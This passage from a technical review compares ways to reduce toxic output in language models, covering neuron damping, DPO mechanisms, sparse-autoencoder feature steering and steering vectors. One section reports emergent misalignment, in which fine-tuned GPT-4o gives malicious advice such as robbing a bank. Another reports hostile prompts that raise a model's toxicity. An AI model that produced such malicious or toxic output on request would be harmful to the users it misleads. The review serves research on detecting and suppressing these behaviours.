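With AurA, every model lost points on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and gained them on TruthfulQA. The average scores barely changed, so they don't show the loss of recall, and the paper concludes that AurA preserves common-sense abilities. Falcon-7B's TriviaQA score fell by 15.5 points, partly because the scoring accepts "Baltimore" but rejects "The Orioles come from Baltimore." When Suau and colleagues accepted such longer answers, the loss shrank to about 9 points, which is still almost a quarter of the questions that Falcon-7B had answered correctly.

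Zeroing was worse for recall in the models where it reduced toxicity most. Llama 2's TriviaQA score fell from 49.0 to 31.8, and Mistral's fell from 59.3 to 52.8. On Mistral, a user can choose zeroing for lower toxicity or AurA for better recall.

AurA also lowers the probability that the model assigns to toxic text, as intended. Mistral's perplexity on toxic comments rose from 168 to 299, and Llama 2's rose from 57 to more than 3,800. Llama 2 nevertheless remained the more toxic of the two when generating text. Perplexity can rise sharply because a few tokens have become extremely improbable, while other insults remain likely enough to appear. A model edited this way might also be worse at interpreting abusive text, which would matter to anyone using it to moderate comments or summarise complaints.

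### Instructions that ask for toxicity

A chatbot usually has instructions in its prompt. Suau and colleagues put 11 polite and 12 hostile instructions before the test prompts and ran Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions, with and without AurA. The model's toxicity was 0.385 without AurA or any of these instructions.

The polite instructions lowered toxicity by an average factor of only 1.28, and two of them raised it slightly. AurA alone lowered it to 0.175, further than any polite instruction did, and combining AurA with the instructions lowered it by an average factor of 2.35. The instructions' weak effect may be due more to the model, a small one from 2023, than to a general limit of instructions.

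The hostile instructions raised toxicity to as much as 0.860. AurA brought it below the original 0.385 for 10 of the 12 instructions. The exceptions were an instruction to be as harmful and unethical as possible, which still gave 0.612, and one to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", which gave 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Jigsaw comments don't capture ideas such as being unethical or foolish, so the search didn't find the neurons for them.

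These results support using AurA as a second layer of protection alongside instructions. But the researchers wrote the hostile instructions themselves and did not adapt them to the edited model. An attacker who could try thousands of prompts would look for others like the two that succeeded.

### Toxic neurons and preference training

AurA edits a large part of the model, but toxicity might sit in a few neurons that a better search could find. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, starting from what a neuron adds to the output rather than what it detects.

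They first trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final vectors, with 94% accuracy. The classifier's weights form a direction in activation space that points from harmless to toxic text. Each feed-forward neuron has a value vector, the fixed direction it adds to the model's vector. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with the classifier's direction. Some of these neurons promote swearwords, and others promote words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

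Subtracting one of these value vectors from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3. With the vector subtracted, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". The subtraction applied at every position, including those where the neuron was inactive, so it differs from switching the neuron off. The direction therefore matters, but other neurons also contribute to it.

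Lee and colleagues then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, using 24,576 pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations. DPO lowered toxicity to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic value vectors. Tiny changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the model's vectors so that the toxic neurons became less active. They describe the training as bypassing the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

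Multiplying the input weights of only seven toxic neurons by ten raised the DPO-trained model's toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and left perplexity unchanged. Amplifying seven neurons can make a model toxic, but the multiplication drives them far beyond their normal range, so it doesn't show that ordinary toxic output depends on them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect comes from damping toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked only by damping these neurons, this would reduce toxicity as much as DPO did. They tested neurons that promote toxic tokens and, as a second selection, the 256 neurons whose value vectors align best with a toxicity classifier.

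| Model | Toxicity, original | After DPO | DPO's reduction explained by neurons with toxic tokens | Explained by the 256 best-aligned neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 2.0% (7 neurons) | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.4% (3 neurons) | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.6% (14 neurons) | 16.5% |

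The toxic neurons account for the least of DPO's effect in the newer models, so results from GPT-2 exaggerate their role. The rest of the effect came from small changes in a very large number of neurons. A neuron can reduce toxicity either by pushing less towards toxic words or by pushing more strongly away from them. Yang and colleagues divided both kinds by whether the neuron's activation was originally positive or negative, which gave four groups containing slightly more than half of all feed-forward neurons. Setting all four groups to their values after DPO lowered toxicity further than DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma.

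This finding led to an edit that needs no preference training. It changes the activations of 55% of the feed-forward neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up instead of cancelling out. If 10,000 neurons each shift the result by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 100, whereas shifts in random directions would typically add up to about 1.

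The edit barely changed perplexity, but it made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap less with the originals. In Llama, this overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

DPO works partly by strengthening neurons that push away from toxic words, which make up about half of the neurons in the four groups in each model. AurA doesn't use this mechanism, since it only turns neurons down and ignores those that respond more to harmless sentences than to toxic ones.

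### Localised or distributed?

The study by Yang and colleagues gives stronger evidence about how DPO works than about where toxicity is located in the model. DPO damps the toxic neurons only slightly, so copying their values after DPO tests only slight damping. Switching the same neurons off completely might reduce toxicity much more. Their definition also treats toxicity as a single direction. When they allowed several directions in GPT-2, a neuron could push towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so which neurons count as toxic depends partly on the kind of toxicity being considered.

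The damping experiments partly fill this gap because they use much stronger edits. In MPT-7B, the best uniform damping halved the activations of the selected neurons, but more than 40% of the original toxicity remained. This is evidence against the toxicity coming from only a handful of neurons, at least among those identifiable by AUROC.

AurA did not search attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. *CausalDetox* (2026) edited a small number of them in LLaMA-3-8B. Editing 18 heads lowered the toxicity score only from 0.250 to 0.238, but editing 36 lowered it to 0.183, and perplexity hardly changed. Adapting the edit to each input lowered the score further, to 0.173. Human-rated toxicity fell by 23.3%. The large gain from the second 18 heads suggests that the effect doesn't come from a few dominant heads.

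Research on other concepts suggests that small sets of neurons can do more if researchers choose the neurons together. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) selected single values inside attention heads and repeatedly adjusted which ones to edit and how strongly. Across 12 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, editing 1 to 64 of these neurons was usually enough to make a model perform the task without examples. With so few neurons, spreading them over several layers worked clearly better than using one layer.

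They also found that neurons interact. Among the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effect on an English–French translation task, some lowered the score of the correct answer when edited alone, and the best strength for one neuron depended on the strength of another. AurA scores each neuron separately, so it can't account for these interactions. However, these experiments made a model do something, which is easier than stopping it from doing something. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff could also add a concept by editing a few dozen neurons, but they failed to remove a concept.

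In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. About 200 feed-forward neurons could reproduce nearly all of this behaviour while the other feed-forward neurons were held at their average values, and neutralising those 200 nearly eliminated it. Toxic language is a much broader behaviour than verb agreement, so removing it will probably require neutralising more neurons.

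Their results also suggest a way to improve the search for toxic neurons. Selecting activations inside the feed-forward block gave sets about 100 times smaller than selecting coordinates of the block's output. AurA's search includes both, and in MPT-7B a fifth of the candidates are output coordinates. A new search could rank only the inner activations, using their effect on toxic continuations instead of their response to toxic sentences. This would help show whether AurA edits so many neurons because toxicity is widely distributed or because AUROC often selects the wrong ones.

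## Suppressing toxic features found by sparse autoencoders

AurA damps neurons that respond to toxic text, but many of these neurons also respond to other things, which may be one reason the edited models lost coherence and factual recall. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid this problem. If one of its features represents only insults, a developer could turn that feature down without changing the model's other behavior.

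### Why one neuron responds to several ideas

In Gemma-2-2B, the vector at each token has 2,304 numbers, but text involves far more topics, names, styles and grammatical patterns than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents this many ideas by giving each one a direction in activation space, rather than its own neuron, and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because only a few ideas are present at any one token.

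Suppose a model has only two neurons and has to represent three ideas:

| Idea | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Insult | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weather | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three ideas and neuron 2 to two of them. Setting neuron 2 to zero would remove part of the insult, but the rest of the network would then receive the same input for insults and weather.

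### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the model's vector *x* into a long list of feature activations *z*, and a decoder, which turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc · *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec · *z* + *b*_dec

Here *b*_enc and *b*_dec are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many of the activations to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. A standard training loss is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ⱼ|. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the activations, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few features.

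In the example, suppose the SAE has learned the three directions and uses them in both matrices, with constants of zero. A text with an insult of strength 2 gives neuron activations of −1 and 1.73. The encoder multiplies these by each direction and gets −1 for sport, 2 for insult and −1 for weather. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so only the insult feature remains, and the decoder recovers the original −1 and 1.73. The SAE separates ideas less accurately when they occur together. If sport and an insult are both present at strength 2, the encoder gives each an activation of 1 instead of 2.

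A real SAE has to discover the directions, and accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that it has found the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE may therefore have a feature for common swearwords but none for an unusual slur.

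### Zeroing a feature and subtracting its direction

As Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain, setting a feature's activation to zero amounts to subtracting that activation times the feature's direction:

*x*′ = *x* − *z*_f · *d*_f

This changes nothing where the feature is inactive. The equation holds only if the program leaves the rest of *x* alone. If it passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer instead, it also deletes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the measured effect then combines the effects of the edit and this deletion.

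Steering subtracts an amount that someone has chosen in advance:

*x*′ = *x* − α_f · *d*_f

Suppose an insult feature has an activation of 8 at the word "idiot" and its highest recorded activation is 40. Zeroing subtracts 8 at that word and nothing elsewhere. Steering with α set to 40 subtracts 40 at "idiot" and, if applied everywhere, also subtracts 40 at unrelated words such as "the" and "Tuesday". Steering can therefore push the vector well past the point where the feature is absent, to values that ordinary text may never produce.

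Zeroing a feature can also happen too late to prevent an insult. If the feature activates only once "idiot" is in the text, zeroing it there can affect only the words that follow.

### A test on GPT-2 and Gemma

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared these edits at layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that other researchers had published.

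To find toxic features, Goyal and colleagues ran a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each SAE. They listed the five features with the highest activations and, separately, the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then checked automatic descriptions of these features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, and discarded irrelevant ones, which left three to eight per layer. The main results use the features chosen by frequency. A search that starts from swearwords will probably miss features for condescension or veiled threats, and they acknowledge that it may overlook toxicity that depends on context.

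They zeroed features and also steered in three ways:

- Constant steering subtracts one feature's direction at every token.
- Per-input steering subtracts a direction at every token, but only if some token in the text activates a toxic feature above a threshold. If several features pass, it uses the most active one.
- Per-token steering subtracts the directions of all the features above the threshold, but only at the tokens that activate them.

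The amount α is the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data multiplied by a strength from 0.5 to 2.5. Goyal and colleagues first tried basing α on the average activation, but in the examples they plotted, fewer than 0.5% of activations were above zero, so the average was too small to have much effect. At strength 2.5, constant steering subtracts 2.5 times the feature's highest training activation at every token, so it is much more like adding an ordinary steering vector than switching off a feature.

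Each model generated its most likely continuation, up to 20 tokens long, for each of 1,199 prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify scored the continuations for toxicity, and GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations as 0, 1 or 2.

| Model | Edit | Average toxicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Zeroing | Falls by about 0.14 | Little change |
| GPT-2 Small | Constant steering | Near zero at strengths 2.0 and 2.5 (layer 5) | Almost all text incoherent from strength 1.5 |
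| GPT-2 Small | Per-input and per-token | Higher than with constant steering | Mostly preserved |
| Gemma-2-2B | Zeroing | Falls by 0.05 to 0.08 | Little change |
| Gemma-2-2B | Constant steering | About 0.11 at strength 2.5 | Mostly stable |
| Gemma-2-2B | Per-input and per-token | Nearly as low as with constant steering in most cases | Mostly stable, but worse for per-input steering at strength 2.5 in layer 20 |

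GPT-2's near-zero toxicity is not useful evidence, because gibberish contains few recognisable insults. The Gemma result is much better evidence that subtracting an SAE direction can reduce toxic text. However, the judge was told to ignore relevance, so a fluent but off-topic continuation could still receive the top score.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma tolerates the edits because it is larger or because its SAE uses a different function σ. The steering strengths may also not be comparable between the models. They depend on each feature's highest activation, not on the length of the vector being edited, so a strength of 2.5 could change the vector far more in one model than in the other.

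The five baselines were DPO, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, a prompt asking for non-toxic content, ProFS (which edits the weights to remove toxic directions) and LM-Steer (which transforms the model's output word embeddings). Zeroing did worse than DPO on GPT-2, and worse than both DPO and LM-Steer on Gemma. Constant steering on Gemma beat all five at strengths of 1.5 and above. This lead is less certain than it looks because Goyal and colleagues tried each toxic feature separately and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, apparently on the same prompts. They also rated the fluency of the SAE edits but not of the baselines, so a baseline with higher toxicity might have produced more fluent text. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, which put the prompt at a disadvantage.

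The prompts also don't test the main advantage of conditional steering, which is that it should not affect harmless conversations. That would require running harmless prompts and counting how often the threshold triggers steering by mistake.

In a smaller experiment on the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, constant steering in layer 20 lowered toxicity from 0.31 to as little as 0.12. With per-token steering, the model could still explain the history of a swearword and why racial slurs cause harm, although it sometimes garbled the offensive words. This observation comes from reading a handful of answers, but it is encouraging because a model that helps with moderation has to be able to discuss abuse.

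### Why benchmark scores can hold while text falls apart

Constant steering at strength 2.5 left GPT-2 hardly able to write a coherent phrase, but it barely changed either model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The largest losses were about 6% for GPT-2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 2% for Gemma on another task.

The benchmarks compare the probabilities of a few given answers and count the highest as the model's choice, without requiring the model to write anything. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 6, "no" has 5 and an irrelevant token, "the", has 2. Steering lowers the first two to 1 and 0 and raises "the" to 4. The model would now write "the" during generation, but the benchmark still records "yes" because "yes" and "no" are the only given answers.

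Mistakes also accumulate in free text, since each token becomes input for the next. If every token has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, only 12% of 20-token continuations will avoid such an error. A benchmark question usually carries this risk at most once.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models kept their knowledge and had difficulty only in choosing replacement words. That is plausible for Gemma, but GPT-2 Small probably does little better than guessing on several of these tests, so it had little accuracy to lose.

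Steering a more capable model can lower its benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that MMLU accuracy dropped sharply once the steering factor went beyond about 5 in either direction. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar trade-off.

### Feature splitting

The number of features in an SAE's dictionary, called its width, affects how well a single feature can steer. Goyal and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma. Toxicity after constant steering was on average 0.062 higher with the wider SAE.

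The cause appears to be feature splitting, in which an idea that has one feature in a narrow dictionary has several in a wider one. Earlier research found that a feature for words beginning with L split into one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A broad "insult" feature might split into features for insults to intelligence, sexual insults and slurs, so subtracting only one would leave the others in place.

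Goyal and colleagues therefore added up the directions of all the toxic features in the wider dictionary, multiplied the sum by the features' average steering amount, and subtracted the result. This cut the difference from 0.062 to 0.01. The sum covers more kinds of toxicity, but it also steers the model more strongly because it is longer. The sum of five directions of equal length is about 2.2 times as long as each one if they are at right angles to one another, and almost five times as long if they nearly coincide. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the improvement comes from the wider coverage.

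Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption, in which a specialised feature activates instead of a broader one on some inputs that fit both. For instance, a general insult feature might stay inactive at "moron" because a separate "moron" feature already encodes that the word is an insult. Zeroing the general feature would then have no effect there, and someone who saw it inactive would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented an insult.

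Some concepts have no usable SAE feature. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that most features in SAEs for vision-language models were hard to interpret, poor at steering or both, and that concepts users wanted were often missing. They removed the weak features and added a small concept bottleneck for a list of chosen concepts, which improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. They didn't test toxic text, but the same method could add an insult feature if unsupervised training didn't produce one.

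### Why the best detector may not be the best control

In layer 10 of Gemma, subtracting the best feature that Goyal and colleagues found by highest activation left toxicity at 0.32 at strength 2.5, whereas subtracting the best one found by frequency lowered it to 0.11. In layer 20, the two methods did about equally well. So a feature's strong response to swearwords does not reliably predict the effect of subtracting it.

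A feature that detects toxic text well may do little to reduce it when suppressed, because its encoder weights determine which vectors activate it, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the model's activations. Suppose one feature detects 95% of toxic sentences but adds only 0.1 per unit to the logit of "idiot". Another feature detects only 60% but adds 0.8 per unit. Subtracting 5 units of the first would divide the word's odds by 1.6, while subtracting 5 units of the second would divide them by 55.

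Liu and Deng found that features corresponding to input tokens and features promoting output tokens tend to be in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In early layers, many features correspond to recognisable input tokens and hardly any to output tokens. By the last layer, more than half promote a coherent group of output tokens. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, both kinds are common in the first and last layers and rarer in between. A developer who wants to suppress a word might therefore do better to search for features by their decoder directions than by what activates them.

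Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared ways of constructing a single direction for a known concept, with SAE features as a reference. They used ten language models and 15 tasks, including gender, emotion and religion but not toxicity. Given many sentences that could continue with "she" or "he", one method inserts each word in turn, records the model's vector at that word, and averages the difference between the two vectors. Another stops just before the word and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in the vector would make "she" more likely and "he" less likely. It then averages the gradients.

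The first method was best at detecting the concept, and the gradient methods were best at changing the output. This makes sense because a vector recorded after "she" reflects a word already in the text, while steering has to act before the model generates that word. PPLM also used gradients but recomputed them for every token, whereas these averages can be reused. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE features by their activations before the word instead of at it, control improved in most models but detection got worse. Even then, SAE features controlled the output far less well than the gradient methods. Their comparison doesn't use an AI judge, so it strengthens the evidence from AxBench that the best methods for detection aren't necessarily the best for control.

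Anthropic's study shows that a feature's name can be a poor guide to its effects. The study tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, from an SAE with 34 million features. Raising the steering factor from −5 to 5 on a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by 3.9 points.

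These off-target effects occurred at steering strengths where MMLU accuracy held up, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed them. The measurements were noisy, with ten samples per multiple-choice question, and Anthropic steered the model while it processed both the question and the answer. However, raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered age bias by 17% and tended to reduce bias in all nine categories without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In a small comparison, prompting had about as many off-target effects as steering. Steering's off-target effects are a reason to measure political opinions and other forms of bias before and after suppressing an insult feature to reduce toxicity.

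### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

Anthropic began with features whose names sounded relevant. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead looked for features that had changed when a model began to misbehave. They studied versions of GPT-4o trained to give a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong car maintenance advice. These models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a spread of bad behaviour that researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, one trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

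The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer and ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the harmful training. It selected 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the original model with each. For each promising feature, it then adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and it kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

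The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. These effects in both directions, together with the limit on incoherence, are better evidence that the feature controls the behavior than a fall in toxicity alone would be.

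OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that suppression almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The post calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short. Further training worked better. After training on just 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model had a misalignment score of about 0.1%.

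The feature may be more useful as a warning of misalignment than as a way to control it. Its activity increased when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the ordinary test still found no misalignment at that level. It also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Steering towards it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which depended on other features, such as one for sarcasm.

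Despite the feature's name, the study provides only indirect evidence about toxic language. The score measured malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a polite plan for fraud would count as misaligned, while a string of insults might not. Suppressing the feature may therefore not lower a Detoxify score by the same amount.

Later work supports the main finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that single persona features can increase or reduce emergent misalignment in four open-weight models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that became less active during the harmful training. Raising some of these made the misaligned models behave well again, but lowering many of them in the original model did little to make it misaligned. The best way to suppress a behaviour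 may therefore be to strengthen something that opposes it, which is partly how DPO reduces toxicity.

### Do these features beat random directions?

Korznikov and colleagues question whether good scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which they kept part of the network at or near its random starting values. If the learned features matter, the restricted versions should score much worse.

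One version of the SAE let each feature's direction move only slightly from its random start. An AI judge predicted when its features would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs. Another test measured causal editing, where an edit should change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there. This version scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72.

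The word "random" is misleading for this version. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical. A direction that meets this requirement can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still bring the restricted SAE's directions much closer to learned ones than chance would.

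The stricter version, which kept the directions entirely random, scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would presumably get 0.5. Random directions improved on that baseline by between a third and a half as much as learned ones did. Learning the directions evidently helps with editing, though less than SAE developers might hope. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of the method.

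Liu and Deng's experiment gives some support to the other side. They zeroed features whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, and compared each with a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but promoted no such group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, zeroing the coherent feature had the larger effect on the logit of that feature's top token. This rules out the idea that any edit of the same size would have the same effect. But they chose the features because their directions aligned with particular tokens, so a large effect on those tokens is partly built into the test.

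Simple baselines are a more serious problem for SAE steering than random ones when the concept is already known. In AxBench, steering with the difference between average activations with and without a concept worked better than steering with SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a larger gap on CLaS-Bench, which tests how well methods make a model answer in a chosen language. The difference in average activations scored 84.5, and the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. They caution that the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

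Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that studies disagree about SAEs largely because their tasks and baselines differ, and that a reusable dictionary can still help with exploration. For example, researchers found the toxic persona feature without having to specify the persona first. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they don't report a measured comparison. SAEs have less of an advantage with toxic language because researchers already have many labelled examples from which to compute a direction.

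Goyal and colleagues compared their edits with other detoxification methods, but not with subtracting a random direction of the same length or the direction of a harmless feature. On Gemma, where the text stayed mostly fluent, if subtracting a harmless feature left toxicity unchanged, that would be good evidence that the toxic features are responsible for the reduction.

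## Concept neurons compared with other ways to reduce toxicity

A developer who only wants less abusive text can use prompting, preference training or steering vectors instead of concept neurons. Steering vectors move a model's whole activation vector along a direction computed from labelled examples. They are the closest alternative to concept neurons because they also act during generation and don't require retraining the model.

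### A direction from a toxicity classifier

To build a method called GCAV, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, used a small set of paired prompts, around 100 pairs, that lead a model to write toxic or harmless text. They recorded the model's vector *h* at each layer and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart:

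P(toxic) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The sigmoid function turns a raw score into a probability. The weights *w* point from harmless to toxic activations, so GCAV edits along them:

*h*′ = *h* + *ε* · *w*/‖*w*‖, with *ε* = (*s*₀ − *b* − *w* · *h*)/‖*w*‖

Here *s*₀ is the raw score at the highest probability of toxicity the developer accepts. Suppose *w* has length 2, the limit is 12% (a raw score of −2), and the current text has a score of 3 (a 95% probability). Then *ε* is (−2 − 3)/2 = −2.5. GCAV doesn't edit text that is already below the limit, such as text with a score of −3.

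A user can therefore see the toxicity score the classifier gives each input and how large an edit that score triggers, but can't tell from the direction which words will change. Because the formula moves the score exactly to the limit, a low score after the edit is not evidence that the output will be harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the average Perspective API score and the perplexity of the replies. GCAV-Input uses all the training prompts, while GCAV-Output uses only those whose replies were toxic or harmless as intended.

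| Method | Toxicity, Llama-2-7b-chat | Perplexity | Toxicity, Llama-2-7b | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.181 | 74.9 | 0.415 | 126.8 |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 0.191 | 91.2 | 0.445 | 99.2 |
| ActAdd (direction from prompt pairs, fixed strength) | 0.162 | 100.3 | 0.403 | 129.3 |
| Arithmetic (combines output probabilities) | 0.163 | 78.6 | 0.214 | 384.8 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 59.3 | 0.349 | 116.5 |
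| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 71.8 | 0.396 | 105.6 |

GCAV-Output halved toxicity on the chat model but barely changed it on the base model, where GCAV-Input did better, so a developer would have to test both versions on each new model. Arithmetic's low toxicity score on the base model is misleading, because many of its replies were short and unrelated to the prompt, such as "Me too".

The prompt made both models slightly more toxic. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the instruction itself contained toxic words. The result is weak evidence against prompting in general, because prompting ranked first in AxBench. In Zhang and colleagues' sentiment test on the chat model, a prompt succeeded 52.8% of the time and GCAV-Output 55.7%.

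The table also allows a rough comparison with preference training, which Meta used to make the chat model. The chat model's toxicity was 56% lower than the base model's, while the better version of GCAV lowered the base model's toxicity by 16%. Combining the two methods reduced toxicity further, and GCAV-Output worked best on the chat model.

### Matching toxic activations to harmless ones

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest edit that makes the activations of toxic text resemble those of harmless text. They distinguish this from erasing the concept of toxicity. A model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might well write more toxic text.

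If the edit only has to make the two averages equal, they prove that the smallest one (in squared distance) is a plain shift:

*h*′ = *h* + *μ*_safe − *μ*_tox

This gives some justification for the common practice of steering with a difference between averages. Their second method, MiMiC, also matches how the activations vary around the average:

*h*′ = *μ*_safe + *W*(*h* − *μ*_tox)

*W* = Σ_tox^(−½) (Σ_tox^(½) Σ_safe Σ_tox^(½))^(½) Σ_tox^(−½)

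The Σ terms are covariance matrices, which record how much each number in the vector varies and how the numbers vary together. If the vector has only one number, *W* is the standard deviation of the harmless data divided by that of the toxic data.

Singh and colleagues applied both edits to GPT-2 Large's final vector, but only when that vector was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. A plain shift there is fairly easy to interpret because it changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, so a user could list the words it encourages and discourages. MiMiC is much harder to interpret because *W* has about 1.6 million entries in this model and each number in the new vector depends on every number in the old one.

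On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the shift lowered the probability of toxicity from 25% to 16% and raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. MiMiC lowered the probability to 9% and raised perplexity to 30.7. DExperts, an older method that adjusts the logits with extra fine-tuned models, did better on both measures, with a 2% probability of toxicity and a perplexity of 27.2. But Singh and colleagues took the results for rival methods from an earlier paper, and Jigsaw may have changed Perspective API between the two evaluations. They also point out that their own methods need neither fine-tuning nor gradients during generation.

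Linear-AcT is closer to neuron editing. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, gave each neuron its own linear map:

*a*′ = (1 − *λ*)*a* + *λ*(*ωa* + *β*)

The strength *λ* runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit). To find *ω* and *β*, one sorts the neuron's activations on toxic and on harmless sentences, pairs them in order and fits a straight line. If a neuron has activations of 2, 4 and 6 on toxic sentences and 0, 1 and 2 on harmless ones, the best line has *ω* = 0.5 and *β* = −1, which turns 2, 4 and 6 into exactly 0, 1 and 2. A plain shift would subtract 3 and give −1, 1 and 3, two of which lie outside the harmless range. (The paper's printed formula for *ω* would give 2 in this example. That is presumably a misprint, because the text defines *ω* as the least-squares solution.)

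Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier edits are special cases of this map. AurA sets *β* to zero, so it can only shrink an activation towards zero, even if the neuron's usual value on harmless text is 5. Linear-AcT moves the activation towards that usual value instead. To avoid extremes, it does not change any activation outside the range of the toxic examples. It fits the maps one layer at a time, in order, so that each map accounts for the earlier edits.

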